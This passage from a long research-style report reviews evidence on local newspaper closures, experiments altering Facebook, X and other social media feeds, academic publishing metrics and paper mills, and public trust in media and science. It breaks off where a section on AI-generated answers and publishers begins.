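Both findings face the objection that newspapers close in places that are already in trouble. When a town's factory closes, its paper may close, its credit rating may fall and its moderate voters may leave for the same reason, and no set of comparison towns can match it perfectly. The Craigslist study is less exposed to this problem because the papers were hurt by a website expanding across the country, not by their towns' decline. Djourelova and colleagues found the same pattern in voting, with Craigslist's arrival leading to more party-line voting and more ideological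 polarization where papers had depended on classifieds. Because the designs agree, the effect on voting is fairly credible, but it is small, and national politics was becoming more partisan everywhere during those years.

### How much of this was the owners' fault?

Many journalists blame owners more than technology. Chains own 53% of American newspapers, and fewer than 15% of dailies are independent. McClatchy, one of the largest chains, borrowed heavily to buy a bigger rival in 2006, just before advertising collapsed. It went bankrupt in 2020, and a hedge fund took it over. Keierleber (2026), in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*, reports that in November 2026 McClatchy executives told staff that the local journalism the 169-year-old company was built on was no longer a viable business model. Dick Tofel, a co-founder of the investigative outlet ProPublica,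 expects the city papers owned by financial firms to go out of business because of how those firms run them.

Debt turns a fall in income into a crisis because the interest is due whether or not the ads sell. But it explains the layoffs at large chains better than it explains the closures. Most of the papers that closed in 2025 belonged to small chains and independent owners, and those that closed in Illinois in 2026 were all small or medium-sized. Some owners wanted to retire and could not find a buyer. Costs also rose. The price of newsprint increased by nearly 18% in a year, about five times the general rate of inflation, and by April the country had only one producer left. Many papers could have absorbed the increase if their advertising had been healthy, but newspaper revenue was falling by about 5% a year.

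Americans' trust in the media was falling before social media feeds. Gallup, the polling company, found that 72% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media in 1976. By 1997, before Google or Facebook existed, the figure was 53%. Political attacks probably account for some of the later decline. Among Republicans, trust fell from 32% to 14% between 2015 and 2016, while Donald Trump was campaigning against the press. It is hard to attribute such an abrupt drop, concentrated in one party, to feeds that both parties were using. Feeds may have spread the attacks further, but television also covered the attacks constantly.

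The financial decline of news organisations can be explained without distrust. Someone who switched from the local paper to Craigslist to sell a sofa may have trusted the paper completely.

### What got better

Some publishers replaced advertising revenue with subscriptions. The New York Times passed 12 million subscribers in 2025, and a paper funded by subscriptions has less reason to seek clicks from people who will never return. The model favours national papers, which can sell the same article to the whole country. Fewer than one in five Americans pays for news. In a town of 8,000 households, if a fifth of them each paid $100 a year, the local paper would collect $160,000, which would cover two reporters and leave nothing for other expenses.

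New outlets have also appeared. Medill's researchers identified 287 local news startups between 2022 and 2026, including 75 in the last year (Local News Initiative, *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report*, 2026). Most are digital, so they don't pay for printing or delivery. The Colorado Sun, founded in 2018 by journalists mostly from The Denver Post, won a national Edward R. Murrow Award in 2025. It has no physical newsroom, and its editor, Dana Coffield, told Spinner (*The Costs of the Newsroom Without the Room*, 2026) that she can no longer invite a reporter to pull up a chair while she edits the story. Hartzog and Silbey worry about this kind of loss in training, though AI didn't cause it here.

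The startups tend not to open where coverage is missing. In 2025 they were almost entirely in metropolitan areas, where donors and subscribers are easier to find. Rebuild Local News estimates that 90% of communities that lose a paper get no digital replacement. In southern Illinois, the state's press foundation won a $100,000 grant for a nonprofit service that employs students and freelancers to cover counties without local news and shares their articles with other outlets. At the town paper's rates, that grant would pay one full-time reporter for fifteen months.

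Readers with an internet connection have far better access to sources than they used to. The 75-year-old woman with the sleeping pill can look up the study's abstract, read what a foreign newspaper made of it and check the drug regulator's warnings, all of which would have required a good library in 1995. If her town council streams its meetings, she can watch those too. But she can't easily find someone who has sat through a year of those meetings and noticed that the same contractor keeps winning contracts.

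## Have ranked feeds changed what people know and believe?

Milli and colleagues measured only how people reacted to single tweets. To find out whether ranked feeds have longer-lasting effects, researchers have altered users' feeds for weeks or months and then surveyed them on what they know about recent news, what they think about policies and events, and how they feel about political opponents.

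The usual measure of feelings is affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Respondents rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 35 has a gap of 40, about the average in one large American experiment in 2024.

### Changing Facebook's feed in 2020

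University researchers and Meta employees jointly ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Meta did not pay the academics and could not block their results, and the academics had the final say on the analysis plan.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and left the others with the ranked one. The chronological-feed group spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends. Their political knowledge, positions on issues and affective polarization did not differ significantly from those of the ranked-feed group.

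In a companion experiment, researchers removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. By the end they also knew less about current events, evidently because the reshares had included real news too. Their polarization had not changed significantly.

Many critics blame polarization on echo chambers, in which people mostly encounter views they already hold. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) measured how common echo chambers were among all adult US Facebook users. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from the opposing side. The rest came from sources without a clear leaning. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded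 sources. Politics made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, and news 6.7%.

It is less clear whether Facebook's ranking increased this separation. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a commentary on another paper from the project, argues that the answer depends on whether researchers compare whole websites or individual links. Ranking appears to push liberal and conservative audiences further apart in the website comparison, but makes no difference in the link comparison. The commentary argues for comparing links, because comparing websites can classify a highly partisan YouTube video as moderate.

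Nyhan and colleagues tested what happens when people see less from their own side. For three months, they moved all posts from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a random group within a sample of 23,377 users. These posts made up 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. More of the posts that replaced them came from sources without a clear leaning than from opposing sources. People also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw. None of eight measures of attitudes and beliefs changed detectably, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but an effect of 0.03 could easily have gone undetected.

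### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

While these experiments were running, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The measures changed Facebook's ranked feed, which was the comparison for the chronological one, and Guess and colleagues did not report the changes.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, looked for the effect of the temporary measures in a separate set of Facebook data. They found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% from election day. The drop lasted until March 2021 and overlapped with 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and Bagchi and colleagues argue that the temporary measures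 may explain a considerable part of this gap. The two figures are not directly comparable because the teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a burst of election falsehoods may have inflated their estimate.

People also argued about who knew of the changes. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of the journal *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

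The criticism seriously weakens any claim that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from untrustworthy news. It weakens the findings on attitudes less, but narrows them to a comparison between a chronological feed and a ranked feed that Meta had altered to show less untrustworthy news. The like-minded-sources experiment is less affected, because both of its groups used ranked feeds throughout.

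### Leaving Facebook altogether

Paying people to leave a platform changes much more than reordering their feed, which leaves their friends, groups and habits in place. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) recruited 2,743 Facebook users and paid a random subset to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left watched more television alone, spent more time with family and friends, and felt better. Their political polarization and factual knowledge of the news both fell.

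The loss of knowledge has replicated better than the fall in polarization. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with 2,246 people during the 2022 French presidential election, which offered €80 to those assigned to leave Facebook. They did worse on a knowledge quiz of six real and six invented headlines, and were no less polarized. Many of them said they had still looked at Facebook, so a complete break might have had larger effects.

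Arceneaux and colleagues also describe an experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2019, during the week of commemorations for the Srebrenica genocide. People who left Facebook were less informed and *more* hostile to other ethnic groups. One suggested reason is that users who stayed saw members of other groups express contrition, while those who left talked about the killings mainly with their own group. If that is right, a platform's effect on polarization depends on what people are posting at the time.

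Accounts of another American experiment, run in 2020, differ. Arceneaux and colleagues describe its effects on affective polarization and news knowledge as small and statistically insignificant. Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, report that people who left Facebook recognised fewer current events but became better at separating true claims from false ones. People could plausibly learn a good deal of news and a few falsehoods from the same feed.

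People who leave Facebook apparently do not replace the news they used to come across there by chance. In France, some participants received messages encouraging them to cross-check information and look for news elsewhere, but there was little sign that this made them better informed. Deactivation tests the effect of the whole platform, so it provides little evidence about ranking in particular.

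### Switching X's ranking on

The participants in the Meta experiments had used a ranked feed for years before the researchers removed it. If ranking affects people soon after they start using the feed, removing it later might change nothing. To test this, researchers needed people who had not been using a ranked feed.

In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. That summer, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American X users to spend about seven weeks on one of the two, chosen at random (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). X took no part in the research. About a quarter of the final sample of 4,965 people had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the team could measure the effect of switching the ranking on as well as off.

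Among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. An index combining all the policy and current-events questions moved by 0.12 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21. Affective polarization and party loyalty did not change.

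Among the 3,759 people who began on the ranked feed, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes or on the combined index, which shifted by 0.02 standard deviations.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people follow. Using a browser extension that recorded posts in both feeds, they found that conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed, posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organisations were 58% less common. Some users who saw conservative activists in the ranked feed began to follow them. Turning the ranking off stops new recommendations but leaves those follows in place, so the activists' posts still appear in the chronological feed. By the end of the study, about 24% of the posts in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed were conservative, compared with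 15% for people who had never switched.

The same process could explain why the Meta experiments found no effect on attitudes. Facebook users had joined groups and followed pages under a ranked feed for years, and they kept those groups and pages when the ranking was turned off. This remains a hypothesis because nobody has switched ranking on for Facebook users accustomed to a chronological feed. Alternatively, Facebook's ranking in 2020 may have had less political effect than X's in 2023.

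The asymmetry on X may also come from differences between the people who had chosen the chronological feed and the rest. Those who had chosen it were slightly older and better educated, and more of them used X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the sample to adjust for these differences and got similar results, but reweighting cannot remove differences the survey did not measure. For example, people who bother to change a default setting may react differently to what a feed shows.

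The shift came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably. X's ranking showed more conservative content to both groups, so its effects on opinion went in one direction. A ranking that pushed liberals left and conservatives right could increase polarization without changing average opinion. The figures describe one platform in one summer, and X has since replaced its ranking system.

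### Building a different feed

Gauthier and colleagues compared two feeds that X already offered, but other researchers have used browser extensions to create new ones. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down within X's ranked feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the thermometer gap in this experiment had narrowed by 2.1 points after ten days with such posts ranked lower. This links a specific kind of post to how people feel about opponents, which the Meta experiments could not do because they changed so much of the feed at once. Ten days is too short to tell whether the effect would fade as people got used to the new feed.

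Stray and colleagues ran a longer test, with 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit, from September 2024 to February 2025. They chose three new ranking systems through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, sent the posts to the team's server and displayed the altered version. The control group's posts also went through the server but were not changed, so that both groups had the same delay.

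One of the systems, Diverse Approval, is a direct example of bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that people on opposing sides both value. A language model rated each political post from 1 to 5 on how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican would find it, and did the same for an average Democrat. The lower rating counted:

bridging score = min(Republican rating, Democratic rating)

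A post's score is the lower of the two sides' ratings, and the system requires at least 3. A post rated 5 by one side and 2 by the other therefore fails, while a post rated 3 and 4 passes. Under an engagement formula, a post can do well by pleasing one side and angering the other. The team did not systematically check the model's ratings against those of real Republicans and Democrats.

| System | Change to the feed | Affective polarization (standard deviations) | Time on Facebook (minutes a day) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
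|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raises posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowers insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 | −0.37 | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy partisan expectations | −0.020 | −0.46 | +0.36 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones both sides should value | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51 |
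| Add News | Inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044 | −0.38 | +0.19 |

Across all five systems, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Only two systems had a statistically significant effect individually: the one that ranked toxic posts lower as well as constructive ones higher, and the one that added news. Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect, although the differences between systems could easily be due to chance.

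The thermometer gap narrowed by about 1.5 points, which Stray and colleagues calculate would reverse around two and a half years of the long-term rise in American affective polarization. The result is fragile. The thermometer change is significant only at the looser 10% level. The overall polarization index is significant at the usual 5% level, but it would not survive a strict correction for the ten main outcomes the team had registered. However, all five estimates point in the same direction, and they agree with Piccardi and colleagues' findings.

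News knowledge did not improve, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. Each quiz had only five headlines, some altered to be false, so small gains could have gone undetected. Among participants who were not Democrats, knowledge fell by 0.15 standard deviations. The team examined many subgroups, so this may be a chance result, but it does not support the hope that a better feed will produce better-informed voters.

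Stray and colleagues report that overall time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, and conclude that healthier ranking need not conflict with a platform's business. Their supplement gives almost exactly the same figures for the first two systems in the table alone, so the overall numbers appear to reflect those two. A simple average of the five estimates for X gives an increase of about 0.13 minutes. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which might reasonably make a company hesitate to adopt such feeds.

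### Who took part, and who dropped out

More than 250,000 people started the screening survey for this experiment. Of these, 17,095 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed an initial survey, and 3,739 answered the final survey. About 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic. To qualify, people had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, because the extension could not alter feeds on phones.

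People who quit in the first week do not bias the comparison between groups, because everyone kept the ordinary feed for at least two weeks after signing up. Later departures could have caused bias if the altered feeds had made certain kinds of people more likely to quit. Stray and colleagues found that the treatment and control groups completed later surveys at almost the same rate, and that background characteristics predicted completion about equally well in both. This makes such bias less likely, but the groups could still have differed in ways nobody measured.

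The dropouts matter more for how widely the result applies. People who let researchers read and rearrange their feeds for months may be unusually patient or interested in the payment. The effect on a typical phone user could be larger than the one measured, because participants' phones kept showing the old feeds, which diluted the treatment. It could also be smaller if the people who stayed were the ones who liked what they saw.

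### What happens when everyone's feed changes

All these experiments compare people who live in the same society. Let *S* be the influence of everything they share, such as politicians' speeches, newspaper coverage and the posts available to rank. Let *F* be the influence of the ordinary feed and *F*′ that of the altered one. If the two simply add up, then

measured effect = (*S* + *F*′) − (*S* + *F*) = *F*′ − *F*

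If engagement ranking has led politicians to post insults or editors to choose angrier headlines, both groups are exposed to the result, so *S* cancels out and the experiment cannot detect it.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted their systems for everyone, because creators would have reason to write more constructive posts and calmer users would share calmer material. That seems plausible, but creators also learn to game whatever a platform rewards. If compassionate posts ranked higher, some accounts would mass-produce insincere ones.

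Studies can capture some of these shared effects by comparing places that got a technology early with places that got it late. When broadband reaches one county years before another, or a platform opens at one university before the next, it affects a whole community at once, including its local politicians and reporters. Djourelova and colleagues made this kind of comparison with Craigslist. Gauthier and colleagues, summarising earlier research on internet access and social media, describe the evidence of important negative effects as substantial and rigorous.

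This method has the opposite weakness of capturing too much. Broadband brought search engines, video and free classified ads along with social media, and Craigslist alone affected how people voted. Facebook spread through American universities mainly between 2004 and 2006, before it introduced its News Feed in September 2006, so a study of its arrival there can measure the effect of Facebook but not of a ranked feed.

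### Who sees false claims

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a feed moved 1% of its users by a full standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be 0.01 standard deviations, too small for any of these experiments to detect.

Exposure to false content appears to be concentrated among a small number of people. Stray and colleagues cite several works, including Budak and colleagues' *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), which find that most users rarely encounter misleading or untrustworthy material. Li and colleagues also note that a small number of people consume a disproportionate share of it. This helps explain why experiments that reduce such content have had weak results, since most participants saw little of it to begin with.

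Li and colleagues tracked the devices of 624 Americans during the 2020 election and 1,010 during the COVID-19 pandemic to see whether social media use was related to false beliefs. Every few weeks they asked participants to judge true and false claims that had recently spread widely online. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, people averaged about 0.75. Time spent on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not significantly related to the score. But the participants had volunteered to let a company track them, and may have included few of the heaviest consumers of false content.

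However, *News Use, Political Knowledge, and Misperceptions* (Van Aelst et al., 2026), a survey in eighteen Western countries, found that people who got news from social media and messaging apps typically knew less about politics and held more misperceptions, while users of traditional media, especially public broadcasters, knew more. This and the earlier finding can both be right, because total time on a platform is different from relying on it for news. The survey also cannot show whether people's news habits or their level of knowledge came first. People with little interest in politics may never have watched the evening news, and pick up what they know from their feeds.

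False content can do harm even when its original audience is small. *Citizens Versus the Internet*, a 2020 review, describes evidence that fake news sites and partisan American media influenced each other's choice of topics. A false story that few people read can reach many more if a television host discusses it, and records of visits to the original site won't include those viewers. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) also cites a study in which untrustworthy sources drew disproportionate engagement per follower on Facebook, which is what an engagement formula rewards.

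### Knowledge, attitudes and polarization

The experiments give no good evidence that ranking has made people less informed about the news. Quiz scores fell when researchers removed Facebook or its reshares, and barely changed when they reordered posts. But most of the quizzes test whether people recognise recent headlines, which they can learn quite well from a feed. They do not test whether people understand a budget or know what their town council decided, and they cannot cover stories that no reporter was there to write. X's ranking showed far fewer posts from news organisations, but Gauthier and colleagues did not measure how that affected what people knew.

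X's ranking probably moved some users' political opinions modestly in a conservative direction in 2023. The evidence is one well-designed experiment whose key comparison involved about 1,200 people, so it needs repeating on other platforms. The experiment suggests that a company can shift opinion through its choice of ranking, whether or not it intends to, but it doesn't imply that ranked feeds in general favour conservatives.

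Of the public fears about ranked feeds, the fear that they increase polarization goes furthest beyond the evidence. Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one left affective polarization unchanged on Facebook, Instagram and X, and feeds designed to reduce it have narrowed the thermometer gap by only one or two points. In the United States, that gap has widened by about 24 points over four decades, or 0.6 points a year. The rise began long before Facebook existed, so ranked feeds cannot have started it. They may have kept it going by rewarding hostile politicians and commentators, but experiments on individual users cannot measure that effect.

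## How did metrics and online attention change universities before generative AI?

Universities used metrics to choose among researchers long before social media platforms used them to rank posts. A hiring committee with 300 applicants cannot read everything they have written, so it looks at how many papers each has published, in which journals, and how often other researchers have cited them. *The strain on scientific publishing* (Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues, 2024) describes a journal publication as a "stamp of quality" that universities and funding agencies use to decide whom to hire and fund. Some also tie promotion or salary to publication.

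A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations that its articles from the previous two years receive. A researcher with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers that have each been cited at least 20 times. University rankings combine research figures with others, such as class sizes, and students use them because they cannot try out the teaching at every university they are considering. Many journals now also display altmetrics, which count how often news sites and social media users mention a paper.

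### Paying a department per paper

Suppose a university pays its departments $5,000 for each published paper. A team spends twelve months studying whether a sleeping pill causes falls, fractures and longer hospital stays, and each paper takes another month to write. One paper covering everything would earn the department $5,000 for 13 months' work, or about $385 a month. Three papers, one on each outcome, would earn it $15,000 for 15 months' work, or $1,000 a month. If a rival team writes one paper and spends the two extra months rechecking patient records, its department earns nothing for the checking.

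When a team splits one study into three papers and each cites the other two, the team gains six citations. But journals need six reviews instead of two, assuming two reviewers per paper. A doctor who finds all three papers may also think that three separate groups of patients confirmed the danger.

The number of papers a department publishes can be written as

papers = *K* × *s*

where *K* is how much the department has found out and *s* is how many papers it makes from each finding. When nobody pays per paper, *s* is similar everywhere, so a department with more papers has probably found out more. Once pay depends on the count, *s* varies with each department's willingness to slice, and the count becomes a poor guide to *K*. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops working well once people treat it as a target.

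Rankings have the same weakness. In 2022, Columbia University dropped from second to 18th in the *U.S. News* ranking, although its teaching had not changed. One of its mathematics professors had challenged the figures it supplied, and the university had admitted errors.

### Are scientists really publishing more?

The two main databases of journal articles both listed about 1.92 million articles from 2016 and 2.82 million from 2022, according to Hanson and colleagues. That is a rise of 47%, or about 6.6% a year. (The article gives 5.6%, which would fit seven years of growth better than six.) The number of new PhDs grew much more slowly, so scientists did more writing, reviewing and editing on average.

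But a longer list of papers doesn't prove that a researcher has produced more. Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, points out that if *N* researchers produce *P* papers with an average of *k* authors each, then

average papers per CV = (*P* × *k*) / *N*

If two teams of six researchers each publish one paper, each researcher adds one paper to their CV. If each team also lists the other team's members as authors, the number of authors per paper (*k*) doubles and each researcher adds two papers, although nobody has done more research.

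Leibel examined the first ten years of publishing for about 90,000 scientists, engineers and health researchers at Western institutions. Those who started in 2011–2014 had 22–46% more papers than those who started in 1996–1999, depending on the field, but their papers also had 39–62% more authors. When Leibel divided the credit for each paper according to each author's place in the author list, the later group's output was about the same as the earlier group's in three of the five fields, 9% lower in the life sciences, and 8% higher in chemistry and materials science. The increase in chemistry and materials science disappeared under other reasonable assumptions.

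This counts against the common complaint that young researchers split their work into smaller and smaller papers. An older comparison that Leibel cites also counts against it, finding that life-science papers from 2013 contained more figures and much more supplementary material than those from the early 1990s. But Leibel's sample leaves out people who stopped publishing within ten years and everyone outside the West. Some of the growth that Hanson and colleagues measured may come from these groups, or from senior researchers. Longer author lists also don't reduce reviewers' workload, which depends on the number of papers.

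Publishers had their own financial reason to expand. Under one form of open access, authors pay a fee so that anyone can read the article for free, and the publisher earns more with every article it accepts. MDPI, which charges these fees, increased its output more than elevenfold between 2016 and 2022 and accounted for about 27% of the total growth. It published 88% of its articles in special issues, which invite papers on a theme and often have guest editors. In 2022 it took an average of 37 days to accept a paper, compared with 198 days at PLOS, a nonprofit that also charges authors. Because PLOS and some other fee-charging publishers show no such pattern, Hanson and colleagues blame particular practices rather than open access itself.

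Acceptance times at MDPI were short and became more uniform. Efficient editing could explain the speed, but the uniformity is harder to explain, because a paper that needs a new experiment should take longer than one that needs a few sentences corrected. Impact factors also rose across publishers, partly because papers now have longer reference lists, so a journal could raise its impact factor without publishing better work.

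### Paper mills

Some researchers buy papers instead of doing the research themselves. The sellers, known as paper mills, are firms that offer fabricated or very poor research articles and often places on the author list. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, combined several expert-compiled lists of suspected paper-mill articles and compared the growth in these articles with that of science as a whole.

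| Type of paper | Time to double | Equivalent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected paper-mill papers | 1.5 years | 59% |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 23% |
| Papers with comments on PubPeer, a site where readers report problems | 3.6 years | 21% |
| All papers | 15 years | 5% |

The lists contained 32,786 suspected papers, equal to less than 1% of the 5.6 million articles published in 2020 alone. Richardson and colleagues say most experts believe that the great majority of paper-mill products remain undetected. They also acknowledge that people now look harder for fraud, which would make it appear to grow faster than it has.

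Their evidence that this activity is organised is stronger than their estimates of its growth. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, they identified 45 editors with suspicious patterns, such as accepting far more later-retracted papers than chance would explain. These editors made up 0.25% of the total but handled 30% of the retracted papers, and 25 of them had their own papers retracted there. One company, ARDA, advertised a list of journals in which it could guarantee publication, which grew from 14 journals in 2018 to 86 in 2024. One listed journal, about HIV care, published an article on roasting hazelnuts. When the databases dropped some of these journals, ARDA replaced them with others.

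Paper mills succeed because many employers count publications without reading them. In one survey of medical residents in southwest China, 47% said they had bought or sold papers, written papers for others or let others write theirs. The damage varies by field. Journals have retracted about 0.1% of papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, but at the peak about 4% of those on microRNAs (small molecules that regulate genes) and cancer. Journals are also slow to retract suspect papers. They had retracted only about a third of the 2,213 papers that Richardson and colleagues found were linked by duplicated images.

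### Does attention bring citations?

Papers that people tweet about more often also tend to receive more citations. The tweets might cause the citations, or good papers might attract both. Branch and colleagues (2024) tested this using random assignment in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*. Eleven scientists with large followings each completed ten rounds. In each round, a scientist drew five papers at random from a journal, tweeted about one and left the other four as controls, for 110 tweeted papers in all.

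People downloaded the tweeted papers 2.6 to 3.9 times as often, according to Scimex's *Tweeting about your science paper might not give it the citation rate*. After three years, they had 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another, but neither difference was statistically significant. Tweeting could still increase citations modestly, because citation counts vary so much between papers that a sample of 110 is too small to rule this out.

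Randomized trials in surgery and cardiology found more citations for tweeted papers. In the surgical trial, a network of surgeons retweeted one another's posts, so each paper reached many people in the field most likely to cite it. Branch and colleagues tested a single post from one person's account, and an outside researcher told Chemistry World that several people tweeting might have a larger effect. The surgeons reported their results after one year, when it is hard to tell whether tweeting led to more citations or only earlier ones. Together, the trials suggest that a coordinated campaign can help a paper get cited by specialists, while an ordinary tweet brings readers but few citations.

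A university that rewarded online mentions would therefore be paying for popularity, and academics with many followers would find it easiest to supply.

### Why weak findings can look striking

Small studies produce more dramatic results than large ones, even when everyone is honest. Suppose a drug's true effect is 0.1 standard deviations. With 20 patients in each group, the margin of error is about 0.6, so the study can reach statistical significance only by overestimating the effect at least sixfold. With 1,000 in each group, the margin is about 0.09, and a significant result can be close to the truth. If journals prefer significant results and readers share those with large effects, this exaggeration gives small studies an advantage.

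*Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (2018) cites an analysis in which articles with positively framed titles and interesting phrasing received more attention online. In the Upworthy experiments, by contrast, negative words attracted clicks, but neither kind of wording makes a finding more likely to be true.

### What speed did in the pandemic

Researchers can post a preprint, a version of a paper made public before peer review, within days of finishing it. During the COVID-19 pandemic this sometimes saved time. On 16 June 2020 the British RECOVERY trial announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The team posted the preprint six days later, more than three weeks before the journal version appeared. Hospitals already had the drug, and their doctors could read the evidence before peer review was finished.

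The case of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug tried against Covid-19, shows how research can mislead people when it is published and promoted quickly. In March 2020 a French team reported, from a study of 36 patients, that the drug cleared the virus, and a journal accepted the paper about a day after receiving it. President Trump promoted the drug within days. In June the RECOVERY trial found that it did not help patients hospitalized with Covid-19, but the journal did not retract the French paper until December 2024.

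Conventional peer review failed during the same months. On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a paper linking hydroxychloroquine to more deaths, supposedly based on the records of 96,000 patients. Three days later the World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug. Outside researchers soon pointed out publicly what the reviewers had missed, including that the paper reported more COVID-19 deaths in Australia than the country had recorded. The company that supplied the data refused to release it for an audit, and the journal retracted the paper on 4 June.

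Dexamethasone succeeded because its trial was large and randomized. An early preprint of a weak study would only have spread a mistake sooner. But open criticism can also improve ordinary papers. Four readers published comments on the preprint of the tweeting experiment before the journal version appeared (Chim, Tatarian and colleagues, in *PREreview of Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*). By February 2024, PubPeer users had commented on more than 105,000 papers. Open access also helps readers outside universities, such as the 75-year-old woman, who can now read many studies in full for free.

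### Public confidence in universities and scientists

In June 2026, 38% of American adults had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in higher education, down from 42% in 2025 and 57% in 2015, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Higher Education Slips Back Slightly*. When Gallup asked those who lacked confidence why, 31% cited political agendas on campus, 30% cited cost, 25% cited poor preparation for work, and only 2% mentioned AI.

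Since 2015, confidence in higher education has fallen by 33 points among Republicans, to 23%, and by 18 points among Democrats, to 50%. This year's fall was mainly among Democrats, and 8% of people who lacked confidence blamed the Trump administration's interference in universities. Cost is a separate complaint. Gallup's *College Still Matters to Americans, but Costs Are Holding Many Back* (2026) reports that only 25% of adults without a degree think most people can get a good, affordable education, down ten points in two years.

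Disputes over admissions are not among the most common reasons Gallup lists for low confidence, though some people may count them as political agendas. Gallup recorded the first large drop in confidence in 2018, so the 2019 scandal over parents bribing their children's way into elite universities cannot explain it.

Americans have more confidence in scientists than in universities. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ confidence in scientists*, published in January 2026, found that 77% of US adults have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest, down from 87% in April 2020. Among Republicans, the share fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has hardly changed since. Confidence in all eight groups that Pew asked about, including the military and business leaders, fell between 2020 and 2023, so most of the decline for scientists probably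 has little to do with how they publish.

Feeds may have influenced some of these answers. Someone who hasn't visited a campus for thirty years must learn about its politics from television, friends or social media, and news of a few outrageous incidents can spread widely. But opinion surveys cannot separate the influence of feeds from that of the politics itself. Confidence in scientists, like trust in the media in 2016, fell most sharply among supporters of one party, though supporters of both use feeds.

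Across the 108 countries that Wellcome surveyed in 2018, 2020 and 2025, the share of people with at least some trust in science rose from 77% to 80%, then fell to 72% (Gavi's *Trust in science falls fastest among those left behind*). In the full 2025 survey, 39% of people living comfortably trusted science "a lot", compared with 20% of those struggling financially. In the United States, 52% trusted science a lot, compared with 26% overall (Salisbury, in *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling*). A British survey found that trust depended less on scientists' expertise than on whether people felt scientists were on their side (Research Agenda's *Data* (2026)). Evelyn Gitau of the Science for Africa Foundation similarly says trust fell in parts of Africa because people who struggled to get vaccines concluded that science was not meant for them.

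## What happens to publishers when AI answers the question?

An AI answer is text that a chatbot or search engine writes in response to a question, instead of only listing sources. In 2024 Google began placing such answers, called AI Overviews, on its search results pages, usually above the links. It added a conversational version, AI Mode, in 2025. Chatbots such as ChatGPT give similar answers in their own apps. A reader who already has the answer may have no reason to visit the website it came from, and many publishers earn their income from visits.

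### From question to answer

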